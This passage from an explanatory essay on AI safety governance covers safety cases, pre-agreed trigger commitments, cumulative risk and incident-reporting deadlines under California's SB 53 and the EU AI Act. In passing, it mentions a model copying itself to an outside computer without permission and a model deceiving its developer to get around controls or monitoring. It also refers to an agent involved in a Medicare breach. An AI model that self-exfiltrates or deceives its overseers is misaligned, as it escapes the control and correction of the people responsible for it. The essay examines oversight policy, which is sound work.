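Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only about a year old. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the document full of errors and blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, which the document's writers had been looking to confirm.

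An AI company that has spent billions on a model will be tempted to do the same. Outside reviewers with real access would help, but a company can still redact their findings, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

### Commitments with a trigger

Companies and governments can also decide in advance what they will do if a test result or an event crosses an agreed line. For example, a company might promise to stop training if a model copies itself to an outside computer without permission. Agreeing early makes it harder to explain the event away when a release date is close.

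The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows what can happen without a firm rule. As Price recounts, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's booster seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against going ahead. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, then overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. Seven people died. The engineers had foreseen the danger about as well as anyone could, but *a* was zero. If both organisations had agreed on a minimum launch temperature months before, it would have been harder to argue away in one evening.

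Agreeing on a line for AI is much harder, because the danger may build up without any single step looking reckless. Vredenburgh points out that a rule against any choice with a high enough chance of very serious harm may never apply if people judge each choice separately. Suppose a company releases 20 models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. A rule against any release with a risk above 5% would permit them all, although together they carry an 18% risk. A rule that limited the total risk to 5% would stop the company after the fifth release.

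Vredenburgh thinks accidents are also less helpful with this kind of danger. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from other banks, so small failures didn't lead to stricter rules, even as the system grew weaker. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Governments could test society's dependence on AI in a similar way, perhaps by having a ministry or a hospital work without it for a day. Cappelen and colleagues agree that risk that builds up gradually must at some point pass the acceptable level, but accept that it is hard in practice to know when it has.

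A trigger also works only if someone acts on it. METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July 2026, and the public learned this in November. If a company sets the threshold, measures its own models against it and can rewrite its commitment, that commitment is only as strong as the company's willingness to lose ground to rivals.

### How fast companies have to report

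Companies depend on reports to learn from one another's incidents, and the law now sets some deadlines for reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

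An incident can count without physical harm only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This comes closest to a legal definition of a warning failure. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's annual summaries, which start in 2027, will give only anonymous, combined information, so other developers may learn that deception happened but not how.

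The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which many of the largest companies have signed, gives deadlines for the first report:

| Incident | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
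| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. That fits within the six-month learning cycle assumed earlier, but if AI progressed at eight times its historical pace, 60 days would bring more than a year's worth of progress at the historical rate.

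Governments have much less in place between them. Axios reported in September 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel lets the two governments warn each other, but each can pass on only what its companies have told it and it is willing to share with a rival.

All the deadlines for companies start when the company finds out about an incident. After the Medicare breach, a five-day deadline would have cut OpenAI's delay only from 83 days to 59, because most of the delay came before the company noticed the breach. To shorten it much further, OpenAI would have had to be watching the agent in June.
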